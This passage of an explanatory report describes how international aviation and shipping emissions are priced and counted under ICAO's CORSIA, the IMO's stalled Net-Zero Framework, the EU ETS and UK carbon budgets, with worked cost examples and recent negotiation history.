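An airline offsets whatever remains by buying and cancelling eligible emissions units. Each unit is a carbon credit for one tonne of CO2 equivalent that a project has avoided or removed, for example by protecting a forest or replacing smoky stoves. Cancelling a unit permanently removes it from its registry, so nobody can use it again.

Private and public crediting programmes, not ICAO, issue the units and label them as eligible in their own registries. ICAO's Council, its governing body of elected states, decides which programmes and which of their credits qualify, on the advice of a technical body. The programmes it has approved for 2027 to 2029 include Gold Standard and the Verified Carbon Standard, two of the best-known in the voluntary carbon market.

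The country that hosts the project also has to authorise the use of the project's credits and make a "corresponding adjustment" to its own climate accounts. Suppose a country would emit 100 million tonnes of CO2, but a project cuts this to 99 million. The project sells a million credits to an airline, which uses them to offset a million tonnes from its flights. The country then has to add the million tonnes back and report 100 million when it measures progress toward its Paris Agreement pledge. Otherwise, the country and the airline would both claim the same reduction.

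The adjustment is particularly important for bunker fuels. The airline's emissions appear only in memo items, so the double claim would not show up as a rise in any importing country's total. But the host country has a reason to refuse the adjustment. Once it has sold the cheap reduction, it has to cut another million tonnes to meet its own target, and those cuts may cost more than it earned from the credits.

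### Supply, prices and cancellations

In mid-2025 only Guyana had made credits available, 15.8 million of them, according to CAPA's *ICAO approves additional emissions unit programmes for CORSIA* (2025). IATA (2026) counted credits for 38 million tonnes in July 2026. CAPA's *IATA reports offsetting demand of up to 214m tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that about 43 million were available by the end of October, and that airlines were expected to need between 169.5 and 214.8 million for 2024 to 2026. The available credits could therefore cover only 20 to 25 per cent of airlines' obligations.

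More units are on the way. By August 2026 host countries had issued 42 letters of authorisation covering about 72 million units, though a letter doesn't guarantee that a project will deliver them. Financial Express cites a Reuters estimate that only 11 countries could supply credits. IATA has set up an alliance to help governments with the paperwork, and lists Guyana, Madagascar, the United Kingdom, Zambia and Zimbabwe among the governments that have joined.

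Eligible credits still sold for only about $12 to $13 each in November 2026. At that price, the obligation for 2024 to 2026 would cost airlines roughly $2 billion to $2.8 billion. The consultancy Roland Berger estimated that at prices of $20 to $50 it would cost $3.6 billion to $9 billion, or about 5 to 12 per cent of the industry's projected profits for 2026.

The price may be low despite the shortage partly because airlines have until 31 January 2028 to cancel units for the three years. Many can therefore wait, though traders warn that latecomers may pay more. Buyers may also expect governments to authorise many more credits before then, and they may doubt that every government will punish an airline that falls short. The price alone can't show which of these expectations matters more.

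The deadline is more than a year away, so there is no record yet of how well airlines comply. ICAO can show that states report emissions and calculate obligations, but airlines have yet to cancel most of the credits that are supposed to compensate for the CO2.

### The 2025 Assembly and the goal for 2050

The 2022 Assembly also adopted a long-term aspirational goal of net-zero carbon emissions from international aviation by 2050. Observers watched the next Assembly, in September and October 2025, for signs that governments would weaken the goal. Governments kept it, and the World Economic Forum's *The key takeaways from the latest international aviation assembly* (2025) judged that the path to net zero seemed unaltered "for the moment".

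The Assembly also reaffirmed CORSIA as the only global market-based measure for CO2 from international flights and left the baseline at 85 per cent. It called on states not to tax aviation and to oppose overlapping carbon charges, especially those meant to raise climate finance for other sectors. In 2026 ICAO has used these resolutions against proposals for new levies and against the EU's plan.

CORSIA can't deliver the 2050 goal by itself. Its rules run only to 2035 and don't cover all routes. Even if every airline complies fully, net emissions on covered routes will still be 85 per cent of the 2019 level, before counting the exemptions. The remaining cuts would have to come from cleaner fuels, better aircraft and more efficient operations. ABC Color, citing ICAO, reports that the volume of certified fuels more than doubled in two years, but it may still be small.

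### Objections and replies

Carbon Market Watch argues that CORSIA's aims of compensating for aviation's emissions and promoting its growth conflict. The 2024 figures partly support this. Airlines have to offset 55.6 million tonnes, about 9 per cent of the CO2 from all international flights. For a covered flight that emits 126 tonnes, as in the earlier Paris to Montreal example, the airline has to buy between 19 and 20 units for about $250, or about $1 per passenger with 250 on board.

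Airlines also gain little under the formula by saving fuel. If an airline avoids a tonne of CO2 on a covered route by flying more efficiently, its obligation falls by only 0.154 tonnes at the 2024 growth factor, which is worth about $2. If it avoids a tonne by buying eligible fuel, its obligation falls by the full tonne, which is still worth only $12 to $13. The individual share that starts in 2033 would narrow the difference by raising the reduction for a tonne saved through efficiency to about 0.28 tonnes.

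ICAO replies that CORSIA was meant to complement improvements in technology, operations and fuels, and that the number of participating states is growing. Wider participation is a fair answer to the criticism that CORSIA covers too little today, since the addition of China and India will bring in many large routes. It doesn't answer the objection about incentives, because it doesn't change the price of a unit or the structure of the formula.

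Another objection concerns the quality of the offsets. A credit compensates for a flight only if the reduction would not have happened without the money from selling it, and nobody can observe what would have happened. A protected forest may never have been under threat, or may burn down later. Projects that remove CO2 from the air avoid some of these problems but cost more, and Fastmarkets' *CORSIA Phase 1* (2025) forecast that they would struggle to compete in the first phase with cheaper credits from forest and cooking-stove projects.

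ICAO's eligibility criteria exclude many of the credits on the voluntary market, and its Council can revoke a programme's eligibility immediately. The shortage of eligible units shows that the requirements have some effect. But much of the shortage comes from the need for a host country's authorisation, which prevents double claiming but doesn't establish that the emissions reduction was real.

ICAO can't fine an airline, so enforcement depends entirely on national governments. States agree to follow ICAO's standards, but the Chicago Convention allows a state to notify ICAO that its national rules differ. The annex makes each state responsible for approving and enforcing compliance but sets no penalty for failure. Climate Focus (2026), a consultancy, explains in a legal brief that a state's own law has to require airlines to cancel units and submit a verified report, and has to define which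 units count. Without such a law, an airline may owe units under CORSIA that no court can make it buy.

ICAO publishes emissions data, recommends that states publish each airline's offsetting obligation and the credits it has cancelled, and runs partnerships in which 16 states train officials from 125 others. These measures have worked well for reporting, and if a government sends no data, ICAO can use its own estimate. Cancellation is harder, because an estimate can't replace credits that an airline hasn't bought. If credits are still in short supply in January 2028, governments will have to decide whether to penalise their own airlines for failing to buy credits that may not exist.

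## How the IMO regulates ships and why its carbon price is not adopted

Under CORSIA, only an airline's home government can penalise it. Shipping rules are also enforced by the authorities at any port a ship enters, who may inspect the ship and hold it until the owner fixes a violation. In April 2025 the IMO's members approved a charge on ships' greenhouse gases that would rely on this system. They put off adopting it in October 2025 and again in December 2026.

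### How an IMO rule binds a ship

The IMO's members make most rules by amending treaties they have already joined. The treaty on pollution is MARPOL, which dates from 1973 and has a separate annex for each kind of pollution, such as oil, sewage and garbage. Annex VI covers air emissions. Its 108 parties register about 97 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage.

An amendment starts in the Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC), where all 176 member states have a seat. The committee approves a draft, which must circulate for at least six months before the parties to the annex can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those voting yes or no.

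Once the parties have adopted an amendment, it is accepted unless a third of them, or parties whose fleets make up half of the world's tonnage, object within a period of at least ten months. It enters into force six months after that period ends. PortNews (2026), a shipping news service, therefore puts the expected time between the Net-Zero Framework's adoption and its entry into force at 16 months. Ratifying a new treaty can take much longer. Governments agreed Annex VI in 1997, but it did not enter into force until 2005.

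The flag state then applies the rule to its ships. In the earlier example of a Greek-owned ship sailing from China to the Netherlands under Panama's flag, Panama writes the rule into its own law, arranges a survey of the ship and issues a certificate. Flag states usually have the survey done by a classification society, a private company that sets technical standards for ships and checks that ships meet them.

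When the ship reaches Rotterdam, Dutch inspectors may board it. They normally check its certificate first, and can examine the ship itself if they have clear grounds to doubt its papers. Ships from countries that are not party to the annex get no better treatment. The ship would face the same inspectors even if its owner moved it to a more lenient flag of convenience. The system is weakest for ships that trade only between ports with few inspections.

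### The 2020 sulphur limit

The best evidence that this can work for fuel is the limit on sulphur, which forms harmful sulphur oxides when the fuel burns. In 2008 the parties to Annex VI agreed to lower the worldwide limit to 0.50 per cent of the fuel's weight in 2020, from 3.50 per cent just before that date. They also agreed to review fuel supply, which could have delayed the change until 2025. In 2016 the committee concluded that refineries could supply enough fuel and confirmed 2020.

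Inspectors in port can't see what a ship burned in mid-ocean. From March 2020, the parties therefore also banned ships from carrying fuel for their own use that exceeds the sulphur limit, unless they have a scrubber to remove sulphur from the exhaust. An inspector can now compare the delivery receipt with a sample from the tank, without having to prove where the ship burned the fuel.

In 2020, the world fleet of more than 60,000 ships reported only 55 cases to the IMO in which a ship could not obtain compliant fuel. This figure is better evidence of fuel supply than of compliance, since a ship that secretly burned the wrong fuel would not have filed a report. But satellite images from that year also showed far fewer ship tracks, the bright streaks of cloud that form around sulphur particles from ships' funnels. The pandemic probably accounts for part of that decline.

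Carbon is harder to police in this way. A laboratory can measure the sulphur in a sample of fuel, but methanol looks the same whether the producer made it from natural gas or with wind power, so inspectors would have to rely on records of its origin. The IMO's members planned an expert workshop in 2026 on such "chain of custody" systems, according to the IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026).

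### Efficiency rules and the 2023 strategy

The IMO's binding climate rules so far concern efficiency. New ships have had to meet a design standard since 2013, and existing ships a similar one since 2023. Ships of at least 5,000 gross tonnage also receive a yearly grade from A to E for the CO2 they emit per unit of carrying capacity and distance. A ship that gets an E, or a D three years in a row, has to write an improvement plan that its flag state accepts, but it pays no fine and may keep sailing.

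The 2023 strategy sets goals for the whole sector but does not bind individual ships. It aims to cut annual greenhouse gas emissions from their 2008 level by at least 20 per cent by 2030 and at least 70 per cent by 2040, as WSOC-TV reports in *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). It also aims to cut CO2 per unit of transport work by 40 per cent by 2030. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that this reduction had reached 33.1 per cent by 2025 on one of the IMO's measures.

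Efficiency alone can't meet the goals for total emissions if trade keeps growing. If ships emit a third less to carry a tonne of cargo one mile, but the world ships 50 per cent more cargo over the same distances, total emissions stay the same. Reaching net zero requires different fuels, which cost more than oil, and the Net-Zero Framework was meant to cover some of the difference in price.

### What members approved in April 2025

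The framework would add a new chapter to Annex VI. It would cover ships above 5,000 gross tonnage on international voyages, which PortNews says produce over 85 per cent of shipping's emissions. The IMO says the same rules would apply to ships "regardless of their flag".

Each ship would calculate its greenhouse gas fuel intensity once a year:

**fuel intensity = life-cycle emissions from all the energy used ÷ total energy used**

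The unit is grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule of energy the ship uses. Life-cycle emissions include those from producing the fuel, so hydrogen made from coal would not count as clean even though it emits no CO2 on board. Wind energy counts toward the megajoules, which rewards owners who install sails.

The ship compares the result with two target lines, a looser "base" target and a stricter "direct compliance" target. Both are percentage cuts from 93.3 grams per megajoule, the average for international shipping in 2008:

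**target = 93.3 × (1 − percentage cut)**

The owner of a ship that beats the stricter target earns surplus units and can sell them or keep them for up to two years. If a ship's emissions fall between the two targets, its owner has to buy remedial units at $100 per tonne of CO2 equivalent for the excess over the stricter target. If they exceed both targets, the owner pays $100 per tonne for the whole gap between the targets and $380 per tonne for the excess over the base target. The owner can use surplus units instead of paying the $380 price, which effectively limits what other owners can charge for them to $380 per tonne. These prices apply from 2028 to 2030, and members would have to agree on later ones.

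Suppose the example ship makes five voyages a year like the one from China to the Netherlands and burns 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil. Each tonne contains about 40,200 megajoules, which gives 402 million megajoules a year. With life-cycle emissions of 95.5 grams per megajoule, a typical value for low-sulphur fuel oil, the ship is responsible for about 38,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Its bill for 2028 has two parts:

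- The base target is 93.3 × 0.96, or 89.57 grams. The ship exceeds it by 5.93 grams per megajoule, or 2,385 tonnes over the year. At $380 per tonne, this costs $906,000.
- The direct compliance target is 93.3 × 0.83, or 77.44 grams. The gap between the two targets is 12.13 grams per megajoule, or 4,876 tonnes. At $100 per tonne, this costs $488,000.

The total is $1.39 million, or $139 per tonne of fuel. The table repeats the calculation for later years, with tighter targets and the same ship.

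| Year | Base target (cut from 93.3) | Direct compliance target (cut from 93.3) | The ship's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 89.6 g (4%) | 77.4 g (17%) | $1.39 million |
| 2029 | 87.7 g (6%) | 75.6 g (19%) | $1.68 million |
| 2030 | 85.8 g (8%) | 73.7 g (21%) | $1.96 million |
| 2035 | 65.3 g (30%) | 53.2 g (43%) | Prices not set |

The charge in 2028 averages about $36 per tonne across all the ship's emissions. Pacific island states had asked for a flat levy of $150 per tonne, which would have cost this ship $5.8 million.

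The marginal incentive is much stronger than the average one. Suppose the owner replaces some of the oil with a biofuel that emits 20 grams per megajoule. Each tonne of oil replaced lowers the bill by about $1,150 until the ship reaches the base target, and by only about $300 after that, so many owners would probably stop at the target unless biofuel were cheap. Even so, avoiding a tonne of CO2 equivalent would save a shipowner $380 before the target and $100 after it, compared with at most $12 to $13 for an airline under CORSIA.

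The money would go to an IMO Net-Zero Fund, which would reward ships that use fuels with very low emissions (initially no more than 19 grams per megajoule) and help developing countries with the transition. If every covered ship paid at the example ship's rate, the fund would collect around $26 billion in 2028, based on EDGAR's emissions figure for international shipping and the 85 per cent share. Actual revenue would be lower because some owners would switch fuels or buy surplus units.

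Each ship would have its own account, its flag state would check the figures, and the payment would go to the fund. No country's national total would change, so the framework avoids the allocation question that stalled the SBSTA, but members still had to agree on who would receive the money.

### Two postponements

The committee approved the draft by roll call, and the IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session* gives the result in an annex. China, India, Brazil and the EU's members voted for it. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers voted against, while several Pacific island states abstained because they considered the measure too weak. The United States had withdrawn from the talks.

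| Vote | Yes | No | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: approve the draft | 63 | 16 | 24 |
| October 2025: adjourn for a year | 57 | 49 | 21 |

Much of the industry wanted the rules. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, urged governments in *Support for adoption of IMO Net Zero Framework* (2025) to adopt the text so that it could enter into force in March 2027. But before the special session in October 2025, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge. At the session, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed. Greece and Cyprus, two EU members with large shipping industries, abstained.

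When the committee met again from 27 April to 1 May 2026, nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework. They set up a working group, allowed governments to propose changes to the approved text and tentatively chose 4 December to resume the special session. Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez told them they were back on track but had to rebuild trust.

The working group met behind closed doors in September. Liberia wanted to link the requirements to the availability and price of clean fuels, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). Japan suggested replacing the charge with contributions that shipowners would direct themselves, but other delegations firmly rejected the idea. A Chinese proposal that included reward payments reportedly won broad support. Observers thought at least two thirds of states favoured central pricing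 with rewards for early movers.

The group met again from 23 to 27 November but did not settle the differences. On 30 November, the first day of its next session, the committee extended the session to 4 December, using the day it had reserved for the special session. PortNews concluded that this ruled out adoption before 2027.

### The outline of December 2026

On 4 December the members agreed on an outline for a package of measures that will form the basis of a new legal text. Dominguez said that negotiations in April 2027 would deal with this text and would not reconsider the framework approved in 2025. Gao reports that, under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and the first compliance period would begin on 1 January 2030.

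That schedule leaves little room for delay. A text approved in April 2027 would have to circulate for six months, so members could adopt it in October at the earliest, and it could enter into force 16 months later, in February 2029.

Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline would replace the two target lines with a single line that later splits into two. The outline doesn't give the date of the split or the new targets. If the single line followed the old base target and the price stayed at $380, the example ship would pay $1.48 million in 2030 instead of $1.96 million. If the targets were less strict, as some governments want for the early years, the ship would pay even less.

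The outline also contains an "invest compliance option", based on an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, and similar to the Japanese proposal that delegations had rejected in September. A company that missed its target could invest in projects to decarbonise shipping instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. The example ship's owner could put the $1.48 million into a methanol plant and keep the dividends. If the plant earned as much as the owner's other investments, missing the target would cost nothing. A delegate told Carbon Brief that small island states would be the last to benefit, because owners would choose projects that banks would also finance.

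Accounts differ on how much of the framework survives. The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *ΙΜΟ* (2026), relays a report by the shipping paper Lloyd's List that the framework's core remained intact. But the same report describes a draft under which members might make payments voluntary or drop them. The fund, the prices and the rewards were open to renegotiation. If members make payment voluntary, the rule will still contain a fuel standard, but a ship that misses it will face no fixed cost.

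World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries and says most governments supported the two-tier target and the fund. Carbon Brief counts the EU, China, Brazil and small island states among the supporters. But members have not voted on the framework itself since April 2025, so nobody knows how many would back it under the pressure that has built up since.

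### Majority voting and the search for consensus

The IMO can decide by vote, unlike the parties to the climate convention, but its voting rules make delay easier than adoption. In October 2025, 106 countries voted yes or no on the adjournment, which needed a simple majority of 54. If the same 106 had voted on adoption, the framework would have needed 71 votes, so 36 opponents could have blocked it.

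A government could favour the framework and still want more time, so the 49 votes against adjourning don't show that support had collapsed since April. The electorate also differed, because more countries voted on the adjournment than had joined Annex VI, and only parties to the annex can vote on adoption.

In 2026 the IMO's leadership did not want a vote. Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief tells shipping nations to deliver on global emissions deal* (2026) reports that Dominguez opened the December session by asking for a measure "agreed by all". He later said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the work that follows, such as writing guidelines and setting up verification and certification. The concern has some merit, because a government that loses the vote may still have to certify the ships. But port inspections exist because some flag states enforce rules badly, and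 a committee that waits for everyone to agree gives up the advantage of being able to vote.

The committee can still regulate. At its April to May 2026 session, governments could not agree on a worldwide carbon charge, but in the same week they adopted a costly fuel rule. From 2028, ships in a new emission control area in the north-east Atlantic will have to limit the sulphur in their fuel to 0.10 per cent. The area extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coasts of countries from Greenland to Portugal.

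### The large registries and the United States

Lukas Leppert, who followed the December talks for the German conservation group NABU, saw Panama and Liberia working against the framework alongside the United States, Saudi Arabia and Argentina, according to the Swiss financial news site cash.ch (2026). This is one campaigner's observation of largely private talks. Liberia's September proposal suggests that it wanted weaker conditions rather than no rule.

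Each state has one vote in the committee, however many ships it registers. Tonnage matters after adoption, when objections from parties with half of the world's fleet can stop an amendment. Panama and Liberia together register roughly a third, so they couldn't block the framework without other large registries. The Marshall Islands, the other of the three biggest open registries, has long campaigned for a levy and would be an unlikely ally. Supporters still have a practical reason to want Panama and Liberia's cooperation, since the two countries would have to check the fuel figures for a large share of the ships.

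The United States registers few large merchant ships, so its influence comes from outside the IMO's voting rules. It threatened sanctions, visa restrictions, and extra port fees for ships linked to countries that supported the framework. IMO rules are enforceable because port states control access to their ports, and the United States proposed to use that control to block an IMO rule. Lloyd's List describes the result as an unofficial American veto.

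It is hard to say how many votes the threats changed. They came between the approval in April and the adjournment in October. The adjournment passed by eight votes, so it would have failed if five countries had switched sides. But oil producers had opposed the charge before the threats, and some shipowners had their own objections.

### The opponents' case on cost and fuel

The US government argued in October 2025 that the framework could raise global shipping costs by 10 per cent or more. The example ship's bill makes this plausible. If fuel costs $600 per tonne, the $139 charge adds 23 per cent to the fuel bill in 2028. If fuel is half of the ship's costs, its total costs rise by about 12 per cent.

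Shop prices would rise much less than freight costs. If sea freight makes up 5 per cent of a product's price, a 12 per cent rise in freight costs adds 0.6 per cent to that price. Remote islands and countries that import cheap, heavy goods would pay more, which is one reason the framework's supporters want the fund to help them.

The objection about fuel supply is stronger. Biofuels made up only 1.2 per cent of reported marine fuel in 2025, although their share had more than doubled in a year. To meet the 2030 base target with biofuel like that in the example, shipowners would need it for about 13 per cent of their energy, more than ten times the 2025 share. They could also use other options, such as liquefied natural gas and wind, and an owner who can't find clean fuel can pay instead, but the standard then works as a tax for that owner.

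Supporters reply that fuel producers are waiting for the rule. Thomas Kazakos, who heads the ICS, said in December 2026 that the industry urgently needed regulatory certainty to unlock investment in new ships and their fuels. Many ships ordered now will still be sailing in 2050. Owners are still ordering many vessels that can run on two kinds of fuel, but some are also ordering conventional ones. German shipowners support a worldwide rule partly because the EU and the UK already charge them under their own rules.

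Governments faced the same uncertainty about supply when they agreed on the sulphur limit 12 years before it took effect, so they scheduled a review. Negotiators are considering periodic reviews for the new package too, so that they can adjust the requirements to the available fuel and technology. Reviews could satisfy a government worried about shortages, but they would not satisfy the United States and Saudi Arabia, which oppose mandatory carbon pricing itself. The United States has instead proposed a voluntary reward mechanism.

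## How the EU and the UK count international journeys themselves

A government that doesn't want to wait for ICAO or the IMO can set its own conditions for using its airports and harbours. An airline flying from Frankfurt or a ship docking in Rotterdam then has to account for the journey's emissions, including those on or over the high seas. The EU decided in 2008 to do this for flights and has done it for ships since 2024. The UK charges for fewer journeys but has decided to count international fuel against its own climate targets.

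### The 2008 rule for flights

The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) started in 2005 with power stations and factories. The EU issues a limited number of allowances each year, and a company has to surrender one for every tonne of CO2 it emits. Companies buy allowances at auction or from one another, and some get part of their allowances free. A company that surrenders too few pays a fine of €100 for each missing tonne and still owes the allowances.

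In 2008 the EU decided to include aviation from 2012. The rule covered every flight to or from an airport in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The airline's nationality didn't matter, and the whole flight counted. The flight from Paris to Montreal in the earlier example would have required 126.4 allowances, and the return flight about as many.

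The cost was small at first. Airlines were to receive most of their allowances free, and an allowance cost roughly €7 in 2012. If free allowances covered four fifths of the flight, the airline would have to buy about 25 more, costing less than €200 in total. Foreign governments objected mainly to the principle that the EU could charge an American or Chinese airline for fuel it burned outside Europe.

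### The 2011 judgment

American airlines and their trade association challenged the rule in London, and the English court referred the case to the EU's highest court. The airlines relied partly on the Chicago Convention, which gives each state exclusive sovereignty over its airspace. They also argued that the charge amounted to a fuel tax, which aviation agreements restrict, and that the Kyoto Protocol required governments to deal with aviation through ICAO.

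In December 2011, the European Court of Justice upheld the rule in *Case C-366/10*. It found that the EU wasn't bound by the Chicago Convention, because only its member states had joined, but it tested the rule against customary law on sovereignty. According to a summary by InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, the court reasoned that the scheme applied only to aircraft that landed in or took off from a member state, not to those that only flew over Europe. The court also reasoned that once an aircraft was on the ground there, the EU could take account of emissions from the rest of its journey.

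The court also held that the scheme was not a fuel tax. A tax has a fixed rate and goes to the state, while the cost of an allowance depends on the market, and an airline with spare allowances can sell them. The court found that countries could meet their Kyoto Protocol obligations in the manner and at the speed they agreed on, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. The airlines therefore couldn't use the protocol's clause on ICAO to block the EU's rule.

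The judgment settled the matter only in EU law. The member states were still parties to the Chicago Convention, and other governments could interpret it differently.

### Retaliation and retreat

China barred its airlines from joining the scheme without permission, and India told its airlines not to cooperate. Airbus complained that China was holding up aircraft orders. The US House of Representatives passed the European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011, and the Senate passed its own version in September 2012. The act allows the transportation secretary to forbid American airlines to take part in the scheme if that is in the public interest, which would have forced them to break either American or European law.

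In November 2012 the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU laws, announced that it would "stop the clock" for flights to and from other continents while ICAO worked on a global measure. President Obama signed the American act two weeks later, so it was not yet law when the Commission retreated. The threat of it probably contributed to the retreat, though, along with the pressure on Airbus.

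The EU has extended the exemption several times, and it now runs to the end of 2026. The ETS still covers flights within the EEA and those departing for Switzerland and the UK. The EU relies on CORSIA for other international flights.

### The 2026 review and the 5,000-kilometre radius

When lawmakers last extended the exemption, in 2023, they required the Commission to assess CORSIA by July 2026. Euronews (2026) reports that one test was whether the scheme covered at least 70 per cent of international aviation emissions, and puts its coverage at about 60 per cent. CORSIA may pass that test later, since IATA's *Policy paper on the 2026 EU ETS revision* (2026) gives an estimate of 85 per cent for its future coverage. But the Commission also had to judge whether CORSIA was consistent with the Paris Agreement, and wider participation alone wouldn't show that it was.

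The Commission concluded in July 2026 that ICAO had not yet strengthened CORSIA enough. It proposed that, from 2029, the ETS also cover flights that depart from the EEA and land within 5,000 km of Frankfurt Airport. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe*, this radius includes Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the main hubs of the United Arab Emirates. It excludes the United States, China, India, Japan and Brazil.

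The plan also exempts routes that produce less than 15,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, and flights involving the least developed countries and listed small island states, according to Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026).

The radius creates large differences in what airlines pay for emissions on similar flights. Paris to Dubai is nearly as long as Paris to Montreal, so suppose an aircraft emits 126.4 tonnes on either route. The Commission values 400 million allowances at about €30 billion, or €75 each. At that price, the airline would pay about €9,500 for the Dubai flight's allowances, or €38 for each of 250 passengers. For the Montreal flight, it would pay only about $250, as CORSIA requires.

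The choice has more to do with politics than with climate policy. Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the Commission first planned to cover all departing flights, but departments responsible for transport, industry and trade resisted, partly because they feared retaliation. Exame also gives a more practical reason for the radius, which is to stop airlines from shifting connections to hubs such as Istanbul and Dubai. When a passenger flies from Lyon to Tokyo, the airline now needs allowances for the first flight if the connection is in Frankfurt, but not if it is in Istanbul. The proposal would remove that advantage.

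The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) calls the new scope half-hearted. In *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport*, it says that more than half of the EU's aviation emissions have escaped carbon pricing. According to Exame, the group estimates that about 47 per cent would still escape under the proposal and that including those flights could raise €4.2 billion. If the two shares are comparable, the extension would cover only a small part of the emissions that have escaped pricing so far.

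The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree on it, which they aim to do by early 2027. If the exemption lapses without a replacement, the 2008 scope formally applies again. But airlines wouldn't have to surrender allowances for 2027 until September 2028, so lawmakers have some time to prevent that.

### Half of a voyage

Shipping entered the ETS in January 2024. It covers cargo and passenger ships of at least 5,000 gross tonnage, under any flag. The ETS counts all emissions from voyages between two EU ports and from ships in an EU port, and half the emissions from voyages between an EU port and a port elsewhere, in either direction.

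Suppose the earlier ship, which burns 2,000 tonnes of fuel from China to Rotterdam, then burns 200 tonnes going on to Lisbon.

| Voyage | CO2 emitted | Share that counts | Allowances owed | Cost at €75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China to Rotterdam | 6,300 t | 50% | 3,150 | €236,000 |
| Rotterdam to Lisbon | 630 t | 100% | 630 | €47,000 |

These amounts are for 2026. The EU phased the charge in, so companies owed allowances for only 40 per cent of the counted emissions in 2024 and 70 per cent in 2025. For the voyage from China, that meant 1,260 allowances in 2024 and 2,205 in 2025. The full charge is similar to the about $278,000 that the IMO's stalled framework would have cost the same voyage in 2028.

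The responsible company is the ship's owner, or a manager that has taken over the duty. One member state supervises each company, normally the state where the company is registered. For a company from outside the EU, it is the state where the company's ships have called most often. Greece would therefore supervise the Greek owner of the example ship, even if the ship moved from Panama's register to Liberia's. If a company fails to comply for two or more reporting periods, member states can refuse entry to its ships.

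### Stops at nearby ports

Companies can try to shorten the voyage that counts. Suppose the ship from China stops in Morocco after burning 90 per cent of the fuel for its trip. If that stop starts a new voyage, the first leg lies wholly outside the EU, and only half of the last 630 tonnes counts. The owner would owe 315 allowances instead of 3,150 and save about €213,000, minus the cost of the extra stop.

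The EU has two safeguards. A stop starts a new voyage only if the ship loads or unloads cargo or passengers there, so a stop for fuel or repairs has no effect. For container ships, the EU also ignores stops at a list of nearby ports that specialise in transhipment, the transfer of containers from one ship to another. A port goes on the list if it lies within 300 nautical miles of an EU port and transhipment makes up more than 65 per cent of its container traffic. The first list named Tanger Med in Morocco and East Port Said in Egypt. A container ship that stops at Tanger Med on the way from China to Rotterdam still owes 3,150 allowances.

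The list doesn't affect a ship that turns back before reaching an EU port. If a ship from China unloads everything at Tanger Med and smaller ships carry the containers to Europe, none of the emissions from the long voyage count, and only half of those from the smaller ships' voyages do.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would tighten the rules by lowering the transhipment threshold to 50 per cent and adding to the list suitably equipped container ports within 150 nautical miles of an EU port, unless their country has equivalent measures. The Commission would review the list every year instead of every two years. The proposal would also temporarily exempt some long voyages by large container ships so that they keep calling at EU ports. This exemption may save port business, but it would give up part of the charge.

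There is little evidence that companies have actually avoided the charge. The Commission justifies the stricter rule by some ports' "high potential to attract" traffic, but gives no figure there for traffic that has already moved. The first years are also hard to interpret because attacks on ships in the Red Sea began shortly before the charge did. Many container lines diverted around Africa, which made Tanger Med a convenient stop and East Port Said a less convenient one, regardless of the price of allowances. A rise in Moroccan transhipment since 2024 is therefore weak evidence of evasion. Companies also had less reason to evade the charge in its first two years, when it was low, than they have now.

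Revenue from shipping is also hard to isolate, because shipping companies buy the same allowances as power stations. The EU added 78.4 million allowances to its limit for 2024 to make room for ships. If the counted emissions were about that large each year and each allowance cost €75, companies owed allowances worth roughly €2.4 billion for 2024 and €4.1 billion for 2025, and would owe €5.9 billion for 2026. These figures are estimates of scale, not records of revenue collected.

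### The UK's carbon budgets

The UK limits its emissions through five-year carbon budgets under the Climate Change Act 2008. The first five budgets, which run to 2032, leave out international aviation and shipping, but the government set them low enough to leave room for those sectors' emissions within the country's long-term target. In 2021 it set the sixth budget, for 2033 to 2037, at 965 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent and included both sectors. The Climate Change Committee, the government's independent adviser, recommended in 2025 that the seventh budget also include both.

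As of late 2026, the change has no effect on the fourth budget, which is in force until the end of 2027. The order that set the sixth budget also didn't alter the act's definition of UK emissions. Ministers have to make separate regulations to do that.

The UK bases its count on fuel sales, as the memo item does. For aviation, the inventory models fuel use on flights that depart from the UK and scales the result to match recorded sales. For shipping, it estimates fuel use on domestic voyages and treats the remaining sales as international. A ship that arrives in Felixstowe from China on fuel bought in Singapore adds nothing to the UK's figure for international shipping, but if it takes on 2,000 tonnes of fuel there for the return voyage, the UK counts 6,300 tonnes of emissions. The method works better for aircraft than for ships, because ships can easily refuel elsewhere.

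The UK instead counts emissions by journey when it charges operators. Its system, which replaced the EU's in 2021, covers flights within the UK and from the UK to the EEA and Switzerland. It expanded to domestic voyages by large ships in July 2026, and the government has consulted on adding, from 2028, half of the emissions from international voyages.

Counting emissions in a target and charging the operator are therefore separate decisions, as three flights illustrate:

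| Flight | Counts toward a climate target | Carbon charge beyond CORSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Paris to Madrid | Yes, the EU's pledge under the Paris Agreement | EU allowances |
| Paris to Dubai, if the proposal passes | Not yet | EU allowances from 2029 |
| London to New York | Yes, the UK's sixth carbon budget from 2033 | None |

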